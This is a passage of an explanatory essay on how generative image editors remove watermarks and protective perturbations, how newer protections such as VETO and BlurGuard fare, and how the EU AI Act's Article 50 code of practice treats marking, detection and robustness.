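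Pleimling and colleagues treat cropping as an addition to UnMarker rather than part of its method, and count the comparison as a win for the editors. Someone trying to remove a watermark would have no reason to leave out cropping. The detection threshold is also set by a single unmarked image, the one that most resembled a marked image, so the percentages could change with a different sample.

GPT-4o's pictures differed most from the originals. In one example, a white tiger wearing a crown became a visibly different white tiger wearing a crown. In some tests, the researchers stopped comparing GPT-4o's output with the original, arguing that such scores penalise improvements. They instead used scores that rate a picture alone, which can't show whether it is still the same picture.

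### Building the editor into the protection

Protectors who know about this method could prepare for it, and Pleimling and colleagues tried to do so for UnGANable and SIREN. UnGANable normally searches for a nearby picture $\hat{x}$ whose features $F(\hat{x})$ differ as much as possible from those of the original $x$. The new version puts an editor $D$, in this case SDXL, inside the search:

$$\max_{\hat{x}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(D(\hat{x})),\,F(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|D(\hat{x})-x\|_\infty<\epsilon$$

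The researchers tested this on 17 pictures whose original protection SDXL had removed. Three survived, but with so few pictures, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 43%. The score that the search tries to increase stopped improving after four steps.

It is hard to find a resistant perturbation this way. As the paper describes it, the program cleans the picture after each step and starts the next step from the cleaned version, so the editor keeps erasing the progress. Taken literally, the formula also leaves little room for any protection, because it limits how far the cleaned picture may be from the original. The limit allowed a difference of at most 13 levels out of 255 in any colour value, and SDXL's ordinary output already differed from the original by about 7 in a typical value.

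The SIREN experiment is weaker evidence still. The researchers trained SIREN's encoder and its detector with FLUX in the loop, and tracing fell from 99.1% to zero after FLUX cleaned the pictures. But they scored the new pattern with a detector trained without FLUX. An encoder and its detector are trained to work together, so a detector that wasn't trained on the new pattern might miss it even if it survived perfectly. The training error did stay high, though, which suggests that the new pattern was poor anyway.

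Pleimling and colleagues say that SIREN "ultimately" can't have such a countermeasure. But both results look more like failed optimisation than impossibility, and better gradients might succeed, as they did against DiffPure.

Good gradients are hard to obtain here. One shortcut, which Fan and colleagues tried on speech, assumes that the purifier changes nothing. Wang and colleagues found that blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean picture almost unchanged. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean pictures, so the shortcut gives misleading gradients. *StyleGuard* (2025) avoids the full gradient calculation. It adds a little noise to the protected picture and searches for a perturbation that raises the denoising error of several stand-in purifiers and upscalers at once. The aim is to make these models amplify the pattern instead of removing it.

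Some later protections do work against an editor that their developers included in training. Robust-Wide is a watermark whose training included instruction-driven edits. In Tang and Bharati's tests, its detector read 97.1% of bits correctly after an edit by InstructPix2Pix, a 2023 editor, compared with 90.3% for VINE and 81.7% for WAM. After cropping, Robust-Wide's detector read only 53.9% of bits correctly.

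*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) computed protective perturbations directly against FLUX.2, a much larger successor to the FLUX model in Pleimling and colleagues' study. FLUX.2 copies details from a photograph by having each part of the new picture attend to the relevant parts of the old one. VETO's perturbations spread this attention out, so the editor can't isolate the relevant parts. On 300 editing tasks, they reduced the rate of successful edits from 81% to 3.3%. The same perturbations kept the rate to 6% or less on four variants of the model, and a version computed against two different editors at once worked on both.

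VETO doesn't need to know the editing instruction in advance, so it might also disrupt a request to denoise. But cropping and JPEG compression can weaken it substantially. Even after Grebe and colleagues trained VETO to withstand such changes, compression followed by resizing restored edit success to 55% of its normal rate. GrIDPure was harder to withstand. A copier could therefore clean the picture with another tool before giving it to FLUX.2.

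Pleimling and colleagues recommend putting protections into coarse patterns, despite VINE's problems. *BlurGuard* (2025) similarly uses a perturbation with little fine detail. Its developers tried seven purification methods on each picture and judged the protection against the most effective one. They report that the protection withstood all seven and that purification sometimes strengthened it, because purifiers that suppress fine detail pushed the picture further from the original. These results may not hold for future editors. *Copying As Defense* (2026) notes that recent editors use transformers instead of the older network design, and that a protection effective against one kind of manipulation may do little against another.

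Protection can also target the moderation software around a commercial editor. *MIRAGE* perturbs a photograph so that this software classifies it as forbidden content and the service refuses to edit it. The paper reports success rates above 88% on commercial services. Moderation filters can also block harmless images when nobody is trying to trigger them. GPT-4o's filter blocked nine of the 100 harmless Tree-Ring images used by Pleimling and colleagues. Someone running an open model has no such filter, so this kind of protection would not stop them.

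Developers could instead train the editor to preserve watermarks while it carries out a request, as SafeMark does in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026). This would suit a company that wants its watermarks to stay readable, but people who want to remove them would use a different editor.

### Whether newer models remove more

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger and more advanced models are better at removing protections. The two newest open models did best on UnGANable, and the oldest did worst on VINE and the pseudorandom code. GPT-4o cleaned 99 of the 100 pictures on which FLUX had left the strongest trace of the pseudorandom code, which reduced overall detection from 25.8% to 6.0%.

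SDXL doesn't fit the pattern, because it is older than FLUX but removed more of the pseudorandom code, VINE and SIREN. It also changed the pictures more. On images with the pseudorandom code, its output had a PSNR of 24.0 decibels, compared with 28.0 for FLUX. Part of SDXL's apparent advantage in removal came from reproducing the images less faithfully.

A fairer comparison lets FLUX use more noise. At its highest noise level, it left 0.2% of the pseudorandom-code marks with a PSNR of 25.9, and removed SIREN completely with a PSNR of 26.2, compared with 22.0 for SDXL. So the newer model removed about as much while keeping more of the picture.

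Tests from later in 2026 support this reading. In *One Prompt Is Enough*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial editors from OpenAI and Google to faithfully reconstruct watermarked pictures. They tested three older watermarks, with 100 pictures for each combination of editor and watermark. In the table, 50% of bits misread would mean that none of the message is left.

| Editor | Bits misread, average of three watermarks | Bits misread, RivaGAN | PSNR |
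|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 48% | 46% | 14.0 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 47% | 46% | 15.1 |
| GPT Image 2 | 41% | 36% | 17.0 |
| Nano Banana | 33% | 16% | 20.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 29% | 17% | 25.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 27% | 12% | 30.3 |

With each new version, both companies' editors kept more of the picture and, on average, more of the watermark. GPT Image 1, which did so well for Pleimling and colleagues, had a PSNR of 14, meaning that a typical colour value moved by about 50 steps out of 255. It was redrawing the picture rather than cleaning it. If a detector needs at least 23 matching bits in a 32-bit message, and errors are spread evenly, it would find RivaGAN's mark in over 99% of pictures from Nano Banana 2 and about a fifth of those from GPT Image 2.

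DwtDct, a simple older watermark, was the exception. It lost about 41% of its bits even in Nano Banana 2's nearly faithful copies, and a classical noise filter did the same damage. Rewording the request hardly affected how many bits survived, so a provider couldn't prevent removal just by blocking requests that mention watermarks.

Ordinary edits, such as adding a new background or a different object, seem to threaten the best semantic watermarks much less. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight watermarks with five editing methods. After one edit, detectors found the pseudorandom-code mark in at least 99.4% of pictures and Tree-Ring in 63% to 80%, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. One method, run on FLUX, left the pseudorandom code detectable in every picture. It steers the picture towards the new description without first turning it back into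 noise, and the detection threshold was also far less strict than in Pleimling and colleagues' test.

How a user runs a model can therefore matter as much as which model they use. The provider of a commercial editor decides how closely the output follows the input, but a user running an open model can keep raising the noise level until the mark is probably gone. Better models lose less of the picture in the process.

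## The European Union's code on marking AI-generated content

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required companies to make the output of their generators recognisable to software. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can do this. It combines hidden watermarks, of a kind that generative models can remove, with other methods, because no single method yet meets all the law's requirements.

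### What Article 50 requires

The Act distinguishes providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, from deployers, who use one in their work. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

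IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that deployers don't include people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake picture for personal use therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label it, and the provider's machine-readable mark may be the only sign of where it came from.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Deployers got no such extension, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The marking duty now covers both old and new systems, and breaking it can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

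### The Code and its signatories

Six independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the European Commission published on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later judged it adequate. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to show that they comply with Article 50, though the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Other companies must convince national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

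On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX. Several of the editors that removed watermarks in the previous case therefore come from signatories. Midjourney, xAI and Stability AI, which develops SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, are not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to any system they offer in the EU.

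### Two marks and an optional record

Signatories must mark images, audio and video with at least two layers: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) needs no mark. A single layer is also enough for a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if its output can't leave the device.

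Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture. To sign the metadata, a program computes a hash, a short number that depends on every byte of the picture. It then writes a statement that an AI system made the picture, adds the hash and the time, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether anyone has changed it since. IPTC says the only technology that fits the Code's description is C2PA, an industry standard that some cameras and Adobe Photoshop already support.

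A valid signature doesn't make the statement true, and it is easy to lose. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that recompressing a picture or converting its format breaks the hash even if the picture looks the same. A screenshot drops all the metadata.

The watermark is meant to cover this weakness, because it is in the pixels themselves. The Code doesn't prescribe a scheme, so providers can mark a finished picture, as Google does with SynthID, or build the mark into the generation process, as Tree-Ring does.

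With fingerprinting and logging, the provider keeps records of its output and adds nothing to the picture. Fingerprinting, which Google has explored, stores descriptions of the output. Logging stores the output word for word, which suits text better. The first draft of the Code required these methods "where necessary", but the final version makes them optional and does not accept them as a substitute for marks. Signatories that use them must let users control what is recorded and how long it is kept. This protects privacy but could also let someone who plans to deceive others limit the record in advance.

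Signatories must also offer a detector for each kind of mark, normally for free. If they replace a detector, the new one must still recognise older marks. A free detector helps journalists, but people trying to remove marks can also use it to get the kind of feedback that entrants in the NeurIPS contest had. The Code therefore encourages limits on the number of requests per user, but fact-checkers, researchers and some others must have unlimited free access.

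### How robust the marks have to be

Article 50(2) sets four requirements for marks and detectors, and the Code applies them to a provider's methods as a whole rather than to each one. Effectiveness means people can obtain and understand a detector's result. Reliability means the detector is accurate on many kinds of unaltered content. Interoperability means different providers' systems work together, so a fact-checker doesn't have to try every company's detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to achieve this for watermarks, for example through a shared detector or a readable signal in the picture that identifies the right detector.

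Under the code's general robustness requirement, marks and detectors must together perform at their "intended" level after both everyday changes to the content and deliberate attacks, as far as this is "technically feasible". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also summarises the duty as maintaining performance under both.

The detailed wording is less demanding about attacks. Signatories must ensure that their marks are robust to "typical processing operations", which include compression, screenshots, cropping, mirroring, rotation, voice enhancement, adding or removing noise, and printing and rescanning a picture. For "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks", signatories must ensure only that robustness "is assessed". A company that tests its watermark against regeneration, finds that it fails and records the result may have met this duty, although the general wording could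 support a stricter reading.

The Code sets no numerical threshold for either duty. It requires signatories to demonstrate "low error rates" without saying how low, and the provider presumably sets the "intended" level of performance. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against internal ones and can choose whether to involve outside experts. The NeurIPS contest, by comparison, fixed the false-positive rate at 0.1% for everyone. Under the Code, two companies could report equally good results from tests of very different difficulty.

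The code's measure for attacks also suits forged or copied marks better than removed ones. Signatories are to measure whether a detector can verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether someone has tampered with it to misrepresent where the content came from. If regeneration removes a watermark completely, the detector has no mark to check.

In guidelines published on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explains how far "technically feasible" limits the duty. Providers need not use a solution that nobody has yet developed or put on the market. They must keep up with the state of the art, which means accepted good practice, not the latest experimental research. Feasibility also depends on the cost of a solution, but not on what an individual provider can manage, so a small company can't cite its own lack of resources.

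If no available watermark survives strong regeneration, a provider is unlikely to be in breach just because its watermark fails. If a better watermark became standard, the duty would become stricter without any change in the law, since providers must keep adapting their methods.

Some watermarks do not survive the ordinary operations on the Code's list. The pseudorandom-code watermark became unreadable after a crop and enlargement, and VINE after mirroring, so neither would meet the first duty as tested. Noise removal is harder to classify. A classical filter is plainly ordinary processing, but a diffusion model that denoises a picture also regenerates it, whatever the user intends. The Code sets no boundary between the two, so it is unclear whether a mark must survive such a model or whether the provider need only test the mark against it.

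### One picture and an editor that keeps no marks

Suppose someone uses a signatory's generator to make a realistic picture of a flooded street. The provider signs the metadata, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, which is optional. The user then runs the picture through another company's editor. The editor rebuilds the picture, which removes the watermark, and saves it without the old metadata.

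| Means of identification | Where the information is | After the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the original file | Lost |
| Watermark | In the pixels | Lost |
| Fingerprint (optional) | In the provider's database | May match, if the picture looks much the same |
| Forensic detector (optional) | In statistical traces of AI generation | May flag the picture, but with no record to confirm it |

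Only the fingerprint can still connect the picture to its generator, and only the generator's provider holds it. A fact-checker would have to know which company to ask, and that company would have to keep fingerprints and still have this one. Forensic detectors are a weaker option. The drafters didn't consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements and allow signatories to restrict the results to verified experts. Goonatilake and Ateniese's classifiers, which look for traces of watermark removal, could serve a similar purpose, but their results would need the same caution.

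The editor's provider may not have broken any rule. Signatories promise to make their best efforts to preserve existing metadata in pictures that users upload, so a signatory's editor should normally have kept the metadata, but the promise doesn't cover watermarks. The Code also forbids signatories to offer or advertise tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" marks. This ban covers a dedicated watermark remover but not a general editor that removes watermarks as a side effect.

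Whether the editor has to add its own mark depends on the edit. The Commission's guidelines exempt standard editing and minor alterations, such as sharpening, minor cropping and "noise reduction or removal" that leaves the meaning unchanged. The exemption is reasonable, because without it, removing grain from a holiday photograph would make the photograph "AI-manipulated". But Pleimling and colleagues also removed protections by requesting denoising. If the flood picture's content stays the same, the picture can leave the editor with no mark, and the law doesn't require a new one.

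A larger change, such as adding a person to the street, does require a mark. This makes the picture detectable again, but the new mark identifies the editor, so a reader could mistake a wholly artificial scene for a real photograph altered with AI. A record of each step would prevent this confusion, but the Code only encourages providers to include one. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works with video, criticised the second draft for this. It wanted information about tools, models and the order of operations to be mandatory, and only personal data to be optional. The final version did not adopt that proposal.

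### When metadata and a watermark disagree

An editor can also attach a new mark that contradicts an old one. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with SDXL and watermarked them with Pixel Seal, a scheme from Meta that stores 256 bits. They signed each picture twice, once with metadata labeling it as made by an AI system and once with metadata that labeled it as edited in a photo program and left out the source field. C2PA permits this omission, so the researchers didn't have to forge a signature or break any encryption.

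All 500 pictures with the misleading metadata had a valid signature, and the detector read 99.9% of the watermark's bits correctly on average. Both checks succeeded, although their results contradicted each other. When the researchers submitted an example to Content Credentials Verify, a public website for checking C2PA metadata, it showed the picture as edited by a person, with no mention of AI. The only warning was that the site didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A commercial certificate would have avoided this warning.

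To fix this, the researchers run both checks and compare the results. If the metadata is valid but doesn't disclose the use of AI, and the detector finds an AI watermark, the program reports a conflict. This method classified all 3,500 test pictures correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped and enlarged, or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. Even the worst of these kept 90% of its watermark bits, far above the 75% needed for detection.

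The perfect score mostly reflects how well Pixel Seal survived those changes, because the comparison uses only a few simple rules. Nemecek and colleagues didn't test a generative editor. If such an editor had removed the watermark first, the program would have found valid metadata and no AI mark and classified the picture as authentic. They acknowledge that this failure is arguably more dangerous than the conflict, since a joint check can't detect it.

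A conflict also doesn't show which mark is wrong. Every picture in the study was AI-generated, so the watermark was always right. Outside the study, someone could discredit a real photograph by copying an AI watermark onto it, and the program would report the same conflict.

The Code partly supports checking metadata and watermarks together. Signatories must provide detectors for both and, where feasible, show which mark a result is based on. The Code has no rule for what to report when the two conflict. It also doesn't require editing software to check for a watermark before signing new metadata, a requirement that Nemecek and colleagues suggest adding to the C2PA standard.

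### Casual misuse and determined removal

The case for the Code is that most people who repost, crop or screenshot pictures usually aren't trying to hide anything. Metadata often disappears in the process, but a good watermark can survive. In Google's tests, SynthID-O survived everyday alterations in nearly every picture. Fact-checkers now have to upload a picture to each company's service by hand, but IPTC expects the new detectors to let outside organisations build automatic checks that work even without metadata. A mark can serve this purpose without withstanding every attack, as long as it is present in most of the AI-made pictures that people share carelessly.

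Someone who wants to deceive others can choose a generator that adds no marks, run an open model and skip the marking step, or remove the marks afterwards by regeneration, which defeated most of the pixel-level watermarks in the earlier tests. If people come to treat unmarked pictures as genuine, the Code could make this deception easier.

The meaning of a missing mark depends on who sent the picture. Suppose half of the pictures that a newsroom checks are AI-made, and the detector never flags a real one. If 90% of the AI-made pictures still have a readable mark, a picture without one has a 9% chance of being AI-made. If the senders have removed the marks from 95% of them, the chance is 49%, almost the same as before the check. In both cases, a detected mark is good evidence that a picture is AI-made, unless someone forged the mark.

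Both readings of the Code are therefore right, but about different users. The drafters' wording, which calls for marks that are robust to ordinary processing but assessed against attacks, fits that division. The line between these users is less clear than the wording suggests, because removing a watermark no longer takes much determination. When an ordinary image-editing model can remove one in response to a short request, some people will do so by accident while cleaning up a picture, and others will do it on purpose with no more effort or skill.
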